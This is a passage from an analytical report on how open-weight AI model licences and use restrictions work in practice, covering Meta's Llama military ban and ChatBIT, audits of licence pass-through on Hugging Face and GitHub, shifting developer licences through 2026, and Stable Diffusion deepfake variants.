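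Mistral then changed direction twice. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 3* said the company was moving its general-purpose models back to the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and in December 2025 Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) put the whole new family under it, including the company's most capable model to date. But for its Medium 3.5 model in 2026, Mistral chose a "Modified MIT License" with exceptions for high-revenue companies, as The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5* reports. A licence of that name, Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), denies all rights to any company with revenue above $20 million a month and refers it to the sales department. Everyone else may use the model "without restriction". The licence excludes companies for their revenue, whatever they would use the model for, which makes sense only as a way of charging those who can pay.

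Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, released its Command R models under a Creative Commons non-commercial licence and sold companies a separate one. Its Command A model of March 2025 had the same non-commercial licence plus an acceptable use policy, with "contact us" pricing for commercial users (Willison, 2025). In May 2026, Cohere (2026) released Command A+ under Apache 2.0 and pitched it to governments and regulated industries. VentureBeat's *Cohere cracks lossless quantization and native citations* describes this as a bet that such customers want to run a model on their own machines without depending on the vendor. The new licence charges no fee and restricts no field of use, so a commercial decision also removed the behavioural rules from the licence.

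These developers appear to rely on customers paying without being sued. Henderson and Lemley found that, by early 2025, some model developers had suspended accounts but none had tried to enforce its terms by seeking damages or a court order. Meta's takedown notices were a much milder step. The posted price suggests that some firms would rather pay than take the weights for free, but it doesn't show how many.

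### Microsoft withdraws a voice model

A developer can also try to withdraw a model after releasing it. On 25 August 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice-TTS, a research system that turns text into as much as 90 minutes of speech with up to four speakers. On 5 September the company announced in *VibeVoice* (2025) that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the code. It didn't say what they had done or how many cases it had found. The project's list of risks includes impersonation and fraud with synthetic voices.

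The withdrawal came too late to stop copies from circulating. By 4 September users had posted a backup of the code, and its maintainers later added support for fine-tuning, which lets people adapt the system to a new voice. Someone also re-uploaded the larger version of the model to Hugging Face. That page still has the notice limiting the model to research, although Microsoft no longer controls the copy. In March 2026 Microsoft still linked to the weights of the smaller version, but the online demonstration was switched off.

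Faster takedowns would probably not have helped much. In 2024 Microsoft deleted a language model, WizardLM 2, a few hours after release because its researchers had missed a required test for toxic output. By then people had already copied it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

Microsoft could still change its next release. When it released a smaller speech model in December 2025, it supplied the voices in an embedded format "to mitigate deepfake risks" (Microsoft, 2025). Users who wanted a custom voice had to contact the team. A determined user may find a way round this, but it is a better obstacle than a sentence about intended use, and it was in place from the first day.

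### How the predictions fare

These cases support Prediction 2 (little inspection). Black Forest Labs collects figures only from paying customers, and Microsoft disclosed neither the number nor the nature of the misuses it found. The cases are also weak evidence against Prediction 3 (outside trigger), because Meta was sending takedown requests about three months before the senators wrote, and Microsoft says it discovered the misuse of VibeVoice itself. Microsoft's conduct is the better counterexample, since Meta needed little searching to find a leak on a public message board.

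Prediction 5, that the text gives way, holds for Meta and Cohere, which both dropped a restriction on business use of their models. Mistral's return to a restricted licence in 2026 shows that companies can also tighten their terms when revenue is at stake. Pricing explains this pattern at least as well as decoupling does, and it also weakens the support for Prediction 4, that companies put their own interests first. Black Forest Labs built reporting around its fees, but it has filed no lawsuits of either kind, so we can't compare how it enforces its terms.

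The evidence for prediction 1, that the texts would be similar, is mixed. Black Forest Labs bans surveillance by users it can't observe, while Mistral's revenue-based licence bans no particular use. Prediction 6 remains untested because nobody measured whether fraud or impersonation fell after GitHub removed 403 repositories and Microsoft removed its code.

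## Meta's ban on military use of Llama

When Meta dropped the research-only limit on Llama in July 2023, it kept its ban on military use. In the autumn of 2024, reporters found that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) had built a military chatbot on a Llama model, and Meta couldn't stop them. US defence contractors also wanted to use Llama that autumn, and Meta gave them permission.

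Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* bans activities that present "a risk of death or bodily harm", including "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" and anything that falls under US arms export rules. The wording is so broad that, read literally, it would stop a clerk from using Llama to summarise an army's canteen contracts, which would put nobody at risk. Meta's published guidance explains what "disinformation" and "critical infrastructure" mean in the policy, but not what counts as military.

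### ChatBIT

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), published in June 2024 in a Chinese journal of defence technology, describes a model called ChatBIT. The six researchers' listed employers include two institutes of the PLA's Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities. They wanted a tool for open-source intelligence, which is intelligence drawn from public material, but existing language models made up too many facts to be useful. They therefore collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune a Llama model with 13 billion parameters to answer military questions.

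ChatBIT's developers compared it with Vicuna-13B, the non-commercial chatbot built on LLaMA. ChatBIT scored 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on four measures of how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. That is a modest gain over a general chatbot with no special training in military subjects. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) gives an example from the ChatBIT paper, a question about the US Army Research Laboratory that ChatBIT answered correctly and Vicuna got wrong.

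The researchers intended to go further and explore "strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making", as quoted in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a Reuters report of 1 November (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). The paper doesn't specify whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" and questioned what the researchers had achieved. Pineau had an obvious interest in playing ChatBIT down, but its small gain over Vicuna also suggests that the achievement was modest.

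### Which licence applied

Accounts of ChatBIT disagree on whether it was built on the first LLaMA or Llama 2, which had different licences. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first LLaMA. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) also names Llama 2. Cheung calls the base a Llama 2 model but cites the February 2023 research paper and a training corpus of one trillion tokens (word fragments), half the size of Llama 2's.

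The base model was almost certainly the first LLaMA. The abstract by Zhang and colleagues, which is about the best evidence short of the model files, gives the name as "LLaMA-13B", without a 2 and with the capitals that Meta dropped for Llama 2.

So the relevant licence was the research-only one. An academic paper may well count as non-commercial research, but that licence also banned military use, and ChatBIT was plainly military. The researchers may not have accepted the licence, however, since they may have taken the weights from the 2023 leak. Meta probably cited the wrong usage policy to reporters, since the *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* and its successors bind users of the later models.

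Other Chinese defence researchers did use Llama 2. Cheung describes a paper from the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned defence conglomerate, whose researchers used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar in simulated air combat. The simulation's reward score for jamming strategies rose by roughly 25 to 31 per cent. Researchers at an institute under NORINCO, an arms manufacturer under US sanctions, worked on adding Llama 2 to simulations of combat forces. These projects are better examples of the policy's failure than ChatBIT, because the policy covered the model they used and radar jamming is clearly a military use.

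### Meta's response

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta announced no lawsuit, takedown notice or other step against the researchers. It had sent takedown notices over the leaked weights in 2023, but a journal article contains no weights to take down. Meta also could not switch ChatBIT off or see how people used it, and it acknowledges in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that this limit applies to all downloaded models.

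On 4 November, three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it was opening Llama to US defence agencies and their contractors. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Llama's licence still prohibited military use. The report on ChatBIT probably did not cause this decision, because agreements with defence contractors take longer than three days to arrange, but it may have affected the timing.

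Meta granted an exception without changing the policy's text. The military clause is still in the Llama 3 policy on Meta's website, and the 2025 *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* includes it too. Anyone with a prohibited use in mind, including government agencies and their partners, can write to Meta, which considers requests "on a case-by-case basis". The FAQ doesn't list who has received an exception or on what conditions. OpenAI, by contrast, deleted the words "military and warfare" from its policy in January 2024. Meta's approach is harder for outsiders to follow, because the public text still bans a use that Meta allows for approved customers.

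### Whether the clause binds firms at home

Cheung calls Llama's restrictions "paper tigers", which is hard to dispute in the case of the PLA, because Meta can't enforce them in China. But they may still constrain a US defence contractor, which has lawyers and assets that a court can reach. The contractor may also run Llama through a cloud company, which can see more of the use than Meta can.

The November announcement is some evidence for this view, since contractors that felt free to ignore the clause would have had less need for permission. But the evidence is indirect, and Meta also had political reasons to advertise its support for US defence the day before a presidential election.

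Meta appears willing to act against people it can identify. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, reports that the company sent a legal notice over Llama's terms to an open-source project called Heretic. A publicly hosted project is much easier to pursue than a military institute in another country. The notice doesn't show that Meta would pursue a US firm for military use, but a cautious legal department would take note of it.

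The clause could be demanding for a firm that followed it. Meta gives the example of an electric company that wants to use Llama to help manage the grid for the City of Burlington. The policy forbids this under the same heading as military use, even if the company is officially certified as an operator of critical infrastructure. The company would have to ask for an exception or choose another model.

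The domestic reply is plausible, but awkward for Meta. If the clause bound American firms and not the PLA, then before November 2024 it mainly kept Llama away from American contractors while PLA researchers used it freely. Meta's exception makes good sense as a way out of that position.

After the exception, the clause in effect required users to get Meta's permission for military work. That may constrain a firm without permission, but it differs from the written policy, which lists military use among activities that could kill or injure people. Soldiers can also kill people with the help of an approved model. The clause may have given Meta some say over which armed forces' suppliers could use Llama openly, while doing little to prevent deaths and injuries.

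### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark

On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model designed to run on a personal computer, under the Apache 2.0 licence. The licence does not restrict what the model is used for, so it allows military use.

A usage policy remains, but in a weaker position. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the page that describes the model to people downloading it, puts only two kinds of use out of scope: use that breaks the law, including trade law, and use that the Apache licence prohibits, which adds almost nothing. The page also links to a "Usage Policy", and Interfaze's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of the description, shows that this is a separate file stored with the weights.

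Unlike Llama's licences, Apache 2.0 doesn't require anyone to follow Meta's policy. Someone who ignores the Muse Glimmer policy keeps every right the licence grants, and Meta would probably struggle to find grounds to sue.

Muse Spark 1.2, a more capable model, came out five days earlier. According to *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026), Meta launched it with closed weights, then promised at the release of Muse Glimmer to publish them. LLM Reference, a directory of AI models, lists the weights as not released.

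Customers who use the hosted version accept a contract, and ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, reproduces the contract's text of 5 August 2026. The contract binds customers to an acceptable use policy, lets Meta keep requests and answers to detect violations, restricts the countries where customers may use the service, and forbids them to train competing models on its output. These terms govern access through Meta's servers, so they don't determine which licence would come with the weights.

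| Model | Released | Binding limits on use | Can Meta see the use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | In the licence, with a military ban | No |
| Llama 2, 3 and 4 | 2023 to 2025 | In a usage policy that the licence makes binding, with a military ban | Not once a user has downloaded the weights |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | None in the licence beyond conditions on notices | Not once a user has downloaded the weights |
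| Muse Spark 1.2, hosted | August 2026 | In a usage policy that the service contract makes binding | Yes |

For three years Meta had attached binding limits to models it couldn't monitor, but among the Muse models it attached such limits only to the one it could monitor.

The most likely reason is competition for developers. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg published an essay alongside the release and criticised US "restrictions" that benefit "foreign labs". *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) describes Meta's attempt to win developers back from Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

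The old terms had also become unpopular with the people Meta wanted to win over. Fortune reported that in 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, issued a definition for AI that excluded Llama, partly because of its restrictions on use. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, called the new licence "clean" and the old ones "janky". Amanda Brock, who runs the industry body OpenUK, welcomed "a true open source licence without any commercial restrictions".

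Brock was praising the end of the commercial terms, such as Llama's limit on very large companies. The military clause may simply have been dropped along with the other terms.

Meta kept some safeguards. It trained Muse Glimmer to refuse harmful requests and assessed the risk that the model would help someone make chemical or biological weapons as moderate or lower. Patience also reports a new independent board structure to govern model releases. These measures apply before anyone downloads the model, so they are a more sensible use of effort than a clause addressed to the PLA.

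### Exposure without enforcement

Prediction 3, that enforcement comes mainly after outsiders expose a violation, is only partly supported. Outsiders exposed the violation, but no known enforcement followed, so the case can't confirm the predicted timing. The Heretic notice doesn't confirm it either, because what prompted the notice is unclear.

The case fits Prediction 2 (little inspection) rather better. The ChatBIT researchers had named their employers and base model in a journal article months before Reuters asked Meta about them. A company could easily overlook one article in Chinese, but Meta's policy relies on other people to find violations and gives an email address for reporting them.

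The 2026 release supports Prediction 5, that a company abandons a clause when it becomes burdensome or stops winning approval, fairly well. The events of 2024 fit it less well. The clause prohibited defence work that Meta wanted to support, but Meta kept the wording and made an exception, which is closer to ordinary decoupling. Meta dropped the wording only when it needed developers who disliked the whole licence. Competition would probably have pushed Meta towards Apache 2.0 even if Llama had never had a military clause, so the release supports the predicted pattern but not any particular motive.

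Llama is evidence for Prediction 1, on similar texts, but the Muse models are evidence against it. Predictions 4 and 6, on self-interest and on enforcement without effect, can only be tested on cases where Meta enforced the military clause, and it has made none public.

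## What happens to licence terms when models are reused

Reporters could find ChatBIT because its developers had published a paper about it. Most people who reuse an open-weight model leave less evidence, such as a line of code in a small public project. RAILs are meant to bind these people too, by requiring those who share a model to pass on its terms. Three audits of public models and code suggest that developers rarely pass on the terms at the last step, when they build a model into an application.

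### Restricted models on Hugging Face

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, counted licences across 1,704,180 model repositories (online folders that hold a project's files) on Hugging Face. Almost 650,000 had a licence, so more than a million models had no stated terms. Behavioural-use licences accounted for 12.1 per cent and open-source licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, for 61.5 per cent. These must be shares of the licensed models, since 61.5 per cent of all repositories would exceed the number with a licence. That makes roughly 79,000 models with behavioural-use clauses and 400,000 with open-source licences.

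Two of the researchers, McDuff and Contractor, had helped launch the idea of behavioural-use licensing, and the paper presents the figures as a sign of growing adoption. But it cites earlier work by some of the same researchers, which found that the share of models with restricted licences had risen from almost nothing to over 20 per cent in the 18 months from mid-2022. Unless the two studies counted differently, that share has since fallen, even if the number of restricted models has grown.

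McDuff and colleagues measured how similar the restrictions were by splitting the clauses into pairs of consecutive words and comparing how many pairs each two licences shared. Some licences were almost identical, and most shared at least 10 per cent of their pairs with at least one other. Ten per cent is not much overlap for legal texts, which tend to use the same stock phrases. The terms for BigScience, Llama and Gemma (Google's family of open-weight models) are more alike in what they forbid than in their wording. All three forbid harassment, but BigScience's terms do so in one short line, while Gemma's policy separately covers encouraging hatred and helping people to bully others.

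McDuff and colleagues also ran a website that generates RAILs. Users got ten mandatory clauses and could add any of fifteen optional ones. Between March 2024 and May 2025 they created 308 licences, and about half customised the list. Disinformation was among the most popular subjects, while few users chose the clauses on warfare and death or injury, perhaps because they thought a text generator was unlikely to hurt anyone. Someone who wanted a licence only for show could easily have ticked every box, so this selectiveness is a small sign that some people think about what they are forbidding.

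Choosing licence clauses is much easier than finding out whether anyone follows them. McDuff and colleagues describe the tools for tracking adherence as "severely lacking". Scanning a project's code can show that it uses a restricted model, but not whether it uses the model to write adverts or to impersonate someone's bank. McDuff and colleagues suggest a public forum for complaints and technical methods for tracing a text or a copied model to its source, but they concede that such tracing doesn't yet work well enough.

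### From models to applications

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) tracked what happened to licences when models were used in software. They collected the records of 1,627,519 models and 364,917 datasets on Hugging Face up to 22 April 2025. They then searched GitHub for Python files containing the names of the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes".

A model's name might appear only in a comment, so the researchers analysed the structure of each file and kept the projects whose code loads a model. This left 136,375 repositories that use 6,999 models. The researchers used a licence-detection program to identify each project's licence and compared it with the model's licence.

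One study examined 362,424 links between a model and a project for which both licences could be classified, and classed 128,568 of them (35.5 per cent) as violating the model's licence. In nearly all of these cases the project had a permissive licence, which suggests to the next user that there are few conditions. In by far the largest group, with 109,214 links, the model had a "machine-learning licence", a category that contains RAILs and similar terms such as Llama's, and the project had a permissive one.

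The 35.5 per cent figure understates how often restrictions disappear, because many of the links start from a model with a permissive licence, which has few terms to lose. Among links from models under machine-learning licences, only 0.4 per cent led to a project with a licence of the same kind.

| Model's licence | Projects per 1,000 that keep the same kind of licence |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning licence, such as a RAIL | 4 |
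| Share-alike, which requires changed versions to keep similar terms | 17 |
| Non-commercial | 67 |
| Copyleft, which requires the whole derived work to stay under the same terms | 253 |
| Permissive | 919 |

The 996 projects may not all have broken a licence. The audit searched for code that loads a model by name, and a project can include such code without containing the model. The program downloads the weights when someone runs it, from Hugging Face, where they remain under their own terms. The project's MIT licence may cover only the code around them. A lawyer could argue that the developer never passed the model on and so had no duty to pass on its restrictions.

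Jewitt and colleagues read the licences more strictly, arguing that machine-learning licences commonly require an application to include the original terms even if its own code is under a different licence. They also ran two older sets of compatibility rules over the data, which flagged only 1.1 and 3.2 per cent of the links. Those rules were written for ordinary software and take little account of use restrictions, so they were bound to miss most of the conflicts the audit was meant to find. Still, no court has confirmed the stricter reading, and if links from machine-learning to permissive licences didn't count as violations, the rate would drop from 35.5 to about 5 per cent.

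### Lost terms and misuse

The 0.4 per cent is the share of projects that pass on the licence terms, and it does not measure how many break them. A student who uses BLOOM to sort film reviews and publishes the code under an MIT licence would count as not passing on the terms, even though the use is harmless. A stalker who builds a harassment bot and includes the RAIL licence with it would count as passing them on.

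The loss of the terms still matters, because well-meaning people can only follow a rule they know about. Someone who downloads the student's program sees an MIT licence and has little reason to look up the terms of the model inside. If that person misused the model, the developer would also struggle to sue for breach, as Meta would have with people who got LLaMA from the torrent.

The audit covers only public code. Companies with legal departments keep most of their software private, and SK Telecom's guide to the BLOOM terms suggests that they are the users most likely to read a licence. The figure for their products could be much higher than 0.4 per cent. The audit also did not check whether licence terms carried over from a model to the modified versions people train from it, which is where one reproduction of Alpaca lost its non-commercial limit.

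### Why the two audits disagree about restricted licences

Jewitt and colleagues classified 114,797 of 605,367 licensed models, or 19.0 per cent, as having machine-learning licences. McDuff and colleagues, studying the same site at about the same time, found that 12.1 per cent had behavioural-use licences.

The difference in sample size explains little. Even if none of the extra models in the larger sample had a machine-learning licence, the 114,797 that Jewitt counted would still be 17.7 per cent of 650,000. The shares of open-source licences in the two audits are also similar, at 61.5 and just over 63 per cent.

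The two studies differ mainly in how they sort the remaining models. McDuff and colleagues counted licences that restrict behaviour, and about 26 per cent of licensed models fell outside their two main groups. Jewitt and colleagues used a broader category of licences written for machine learning, which "often" include rules on use. Only about 18 per cent of their models fell outside the open-source and machine-learning groups. Jewitt and colleagues therefore probably counted as machine-learning licences some custom licences that McDuff and colleagues treated as "other". For the share of models with a list of forbidden uses, 12.1 per cent is the better estimate. The 0.4 per cent figure is for the broader category, so it isn't precise for RAILs.

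### Permissive licences fare badly too

People might drop behavioural-use clauses because they object to them, or because they ignore licences altogether. Permissive licences are a useful comparison because people who redistribute a model under one have to do little more than keep the licence text and copyright notice, which takes about a minute.

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked how often datasets, models and applications labelled as permissively licensed include the full licence text and a copyright notice. They started from 124,278 chains, each linking a dataset, a model trained on it and an application that uses the model. They left out applications with no stars from other GitHub users. In 28,724 of the chains, all three parts had a permissive label, and the researchers looked for both documents in each part.

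| Part of the chain | Number checked | Had both documents |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 23 (2.3%) |
| Models | 4,077 | 132 (3.2%) |
| Applications | 16,408 | 12,172 (74.2%) |

Large organisations did no better than hobbyists. Among the 15 verified organisations with the most followers on Hugging Face, only 7 of 462 models and datasets had both documents. Three of the seven came from Intel, three from the research institute Ai2 and one from Microsoft. None of Google's 116, Meta's 133 or OpenAI's 5 had both.

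These companies were not breaking their own licences, because the owner of a model doesn't need permission to publish it. But developers who reuse their models receive no licence text to pass on. For example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular model for comparing sentences, is labelled Apache 2.0 but doesn't include the full licence text, and 907 applications in the audit depend on it.

It is fairer to judge the people who reuse models on the few models that did have both documents. The researchers found 2,104 links from these models to applications, and the application kept the model's copyright notice in 121 of them, or 5.75 per cent. The rate for machine-learning licences was 0.4 per cent. One audit checked for the words of a notice and the other for a type of licence, so we can learn little from the gap between the two rates, and it matters more that both are close to zero.

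General carelessness probably explains most of the neglect of behavioural-use clauses. Hardly anyone objects on principle to copying a copyright notice, and few people gain by omitting one. The 2025 audit found that developers could have resolved 86.4 per cent of the licence conflicts between models and applications by choosing a different licence for their own project.

Differences between GitHub and Hugging Face may partly explain why developers who look after the licence for their own code ignore the one for the model. GitHub projects usually have a separate licence file, while people on Hugging Face mostly state the licence as a label on the model's description page. Hugging Face asks for a separate file in its policy but doesn't enforce this.

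Copyleft licences are the exception, with 253 projects in 1,000 keeping the same type. Programmers have known these licences for decades, and courts have enforced them. In 2024, a French appeal court awarded damages against the telecoms company Orange for violating one. People may pass on terms more often when they recognise them and expect consequences. Developers who already prefer copyleft may also choose copyleft models, in which case the licence itself changed little.

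The 2026 audit could sample only models that name their training data, which make up 7.1 per cent of models on Hugging Face. Its search for licence files also missed every licence in 6.4 per cent of the repositories the researchers tested it on, but that error rate is far too low to explain why more than 95 per cent of models had no licence text.

### What the main open-weight licences now forbid

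Several developers have dropped use restrictions from their licences, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer. Others have added restrictions based on the size and type of the user's business.

| Family | Recent licence | Changes in restrictions | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (Google) | Apache 2.0, for Gemma 4 | April 2026: dropped Google's own terms, which included a list of forbidden uses | Stated: autonomy, control and clarity for developers |
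| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Apache 2.0 | None: permissive from its first release in August 2025 | No change to explain |
| DeepSeek | MIT, for V4-Pro | January 2025: dropped use restrictions with the R1 model | Inferred: legal uncertainty about untested clauses |
| Qwen (Alibaba), smaller models | Apache 2.0, for Qwen4-35B-A3B (December 2026) | 2023: limit on very large services. Later: Apache 2.0 for many models | Inferred: to attract developers |
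| Qwen, larger models | Custom licences (August 2026), then closed weights for Qwen4-Max (November 2026) | August 2026: some businesses need a separate licence | Inferred: to earn money from hosting and protect Alibaba's own products |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | Kimi K3 License | July 2025: large products must display the model's name. July 2026: large hosting businesses need a separate agreement | Inferred: to share in hosting revenue |
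| Mistral | Apache 2.0 for the Mistral 3 family, a modified MIT licence for Medium 3.5 | 2024: no commercial use of Codestral. December 2025: Apache 2.0. 2026: limit on high-revenue companies | Stated in 2024: partners' profits did not always benefit Mistral |

Google gave the clearest explanation for removing restrictions. Its *Gemma 4* (2026) promises that developers can build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service" and develop their ideas however they see fit. The post doesn't discuss what the old list of forbidden uses had achieved or what would replace it. By then people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants, so Google could hardly have known how most of them were being used.

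DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, attached behavioural-use clauses to its V2 and V3 models but released R1 under the MIT licence, giving up any contractual claim against misuse of that model. McDuff and colleagues think that such changes reflect uncertainty about clauses that nobody has standardised or tested in court. They also cite the image generator Stable Diffusion, which went from a behavioural-use licence to an open-source one and back again, and Dolma, a dataset for training language models. Dolma's use restrictions were removed, which allowed the models trained on it to be released under Apache 2.0.

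DeepSeek also shows that a developer can charge for its service without restricting its weights. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article about Chinese developers' new licences, reports that DeepSeek published new V4-Pro weights under the MIT licence on 13 August 2026 and raised its service's peak output price from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens the same day. DeepSeek's founder had argued that other companies couldn't run the model as cheaply, so free weights posed little threat to DeepSeek's income.

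Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi, made its licence stricter between K2 and K3. Willison (2026) notes that the K2 licence added only a requirement that very large products display the model's name. Under the K3 licence, a company that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if its group takes in more than $20 million in any 12 months. The limit counts all revenue, whether or not it comes from K3. A cloud company with billions in revenue therefore needs an agreement before it sells any access to K3, while a start-up that earns $19 million a year, all of it from selling access to K3, does not need one.

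Moonshot's K3 licence restricts harmful uses only by requiring users to obey the law. The Qwen Community License 1.0, which Qwen introduced in August 2026 for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, adds only that they must not infringe intellectual property. Its commercial terms are stricter than Moonshot's. Any business that sells access to models or offers a general AI assistant for coding or office work needs a separate licence, whatever its revenue. The licence lists two of Alibaba's own products as examples of such assistants, so this requirement seems clearly aimed at Alibaba's competitors. Constantin (2026), in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, points out that the licence also matters under the EU's AI Act, which has lighter rules for open-source models.

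Alibaba keeps its smaller models open. TMTPost's *千问大模型正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* reports that the company released Qwen4-35B-A3B under Apache 2.0 on 4 December 2026. But Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that the company withheld the weights of its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, although it had released those of earlier flagships. Alibaba can therefore monitor the use of its most capable model, though it may care more about selling access.

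A few restrictions have more to do with lawsuits than with revenue. The Chinese company MiniMax excluded the United States, the European Union, Britain and South Korea from the licence for its video model H3. According to Huxiu, an employee attributed the American exclusion to copyright suits by Hollywood studios, and the company cited changing regulation in the other places. Organisations there can still apply for permission if they promise to take compliance measures. MiniMax seems to be managing its legal risk, and its licence shows that a developer can still write a strict clause for weights it can't monitor when its own liability is at stake.

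### Restrictions that developers can check

The evidence for Prediction 1, that policies and licences will have similar texts whether or not the developer can monitor use, has changed over time. In 2025 the audits found thousands of restricted open-weight models, and their clauses covered much the same subjects. By the end of 2026, Gemma, gpt-oss and DeepSeek were available under licences that listed no forbidden uses, while OpenAI still had a long list for its hosted service. Developers now seem more willing to leave out bans they can't check, which counts against the prediction.

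Developers do still copy licence terms from each other. The licences for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next define a hosting business in almost the same words, including the reference to customers' "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". But the clauses that developers have added are mostly ones they could notice someone breaking. A company that sells access to Kimi has to advertise it, so Moonshot can find a violation with a web search. Moonshot has no similar way to find someone who runs Kimi at home to write threatening letters.

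Prediction 2, that there would be little inspection, is well supported. Two of the three audits came from one university group using public records and free software, so developers could have checked for themselves whether projects passed on their terms. The developers' own missing licence texts suggest that they weren't paying much attention. Detecting misuse is much harder, so failing to do it is weaker evidence of indifference.

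Prediction 5, that developers relax licence terms when the terms become a burden, fits Google well. DeepSeek's change fits too, though its motive is less certain, and Stable Diffusion's return to a behavioural-use licence is a counterexample. Kimi and Qwen show that developers will also tolerate complaints about a clause that might bring in money. One of the first commenters on Qwen's new licence asked why the model wasn't under Apache 2.0.

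Predictions 3 and 4 concern enforcement, and the audits recorded none. Moonshot has negotiated with cloud companies over a share of revenue, which isn't a penalty for breaking a rule. Prediction 6 can't be tested here either, because the audits counted licences and notices rather than harm.

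## Image models and sexual deepfakes

Researchers have counted both the models people share for making sexual deepfakes (fake sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent) and some of the resulting images. These counts allow a closer look at whether bans protect people, which licence counts can't show. Developers, hosting sites and payment companies all had rules relevant to this use, but very different means of enforcing them.

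### Stable Diffusion's licence

Stability AI and its research partners released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with open weights and a behavioural-use licence. The RAIL Initiative notes that the licence's drafters adapted it from the BLOOM licence. Attachment A of Stable Diffusion's original licence bans using the model to break the law, exploit minors or harass others. Someone who made a sexual deepfake of a colleague would very probably break the ban on harassment. But no clause mentions sexual images, perhaps because the list came from a licence for a language model, though making such images is an obvious way to misuse an image generator.

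A revised version, the *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License*, followed in November 2022. According to the copy for SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model from 2023, the restrictions were included so that the licensor could enforce the licence against misuse. Stability AI is not known to have sued anyone for misuse.

The licence also gave the company something to cite to legislators. In a document submitted to the US House of Representatives in May 2023, Stability AI (2023) described Stable Diffusion as "subject to our ethical use license". A licence can reassure legislators whether or not anyone enforces it, much like Meyer and Rowan's No Smoking signs.

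Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, call usage terms "effectively unenforceable" for open-weight models. They also compared three generations of Stable Diffusion on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. All three had similar use restrictions, but Stability AI had filtered adult content out of the training images only for Stable Diffusion 2.

| Generation | Adult content in the training images | Explicit variants on Civitai | Explicit variants per 100 others |
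|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | Largely unfiltered | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Filtered out | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 69 |

A variant here is a modified version of a model, or an add-on file for it, that a user made and shared. The figures cover explicit content in general, most of which may not depict real people.

The licence can't explain these differences, since it hardly changed. The filter is a better explanation, though the drop from 37,075 to 186 exaggerates its effect because people hardly used Stable Diffusion 2 for anything. The ratios imply that they made about 76,000 other variants of Stable Diffusion 1 and only about 930 of Stable Diffusion 2. Some users said they had abandoned the second model because of the filter, but it also differed from the first in other ways.

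Kamachee and colleagues also examined ten open-weight video generators, five of which had licences that prohibited non-consensual intimate images. Four of the ten were disproportionately popular for explicit content, and two of those four had the prohibition. Ten models are too few to be conclusive, but there is no sign here that the prohibition made a difference.

### Stability AI bans all explicit content

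Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in force since 31 July 2025, is much clearer than the original licence. It explicitly prohibits non-consensual intimate images, along with any content relating to sexual acts, and it applies to people who run the weights on their own computers. Apart from reporting child sexual abuse material to the authorities, the only sanction it mentions is suspending or ending a violator's access to the company's products and services, which is little threat to someone who already has the weights.

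The policy also refers to Stability AI's newer licences, whereas the first Stable Diffusion models and SDXL came out under RAILs. A user of the older models could argue that the new ban doesn't apply. If so, the policy misses the models that matter most, because people still mostly build explicit variants on the older ones.

One company, Civitai, obeyed the new policy without Stability AI having to sue. Its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), posted two days before the deadline, announced that the site would remove Stability AI's core models from its own image generator to "remain compliant". Civitai ran a public business on servers it controlled, so it could easily have been caught, and it had far more to lose than an anonymous user.

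### Counting deepfake models

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a University of Oxford study, measured how many models of real people were available before the sites tightened their rules. It found 34,439 models on Civitai that their creators had tagged "Celebrity", with a total of 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. Creators uploaded almost 2,400 of these models in December 2024.

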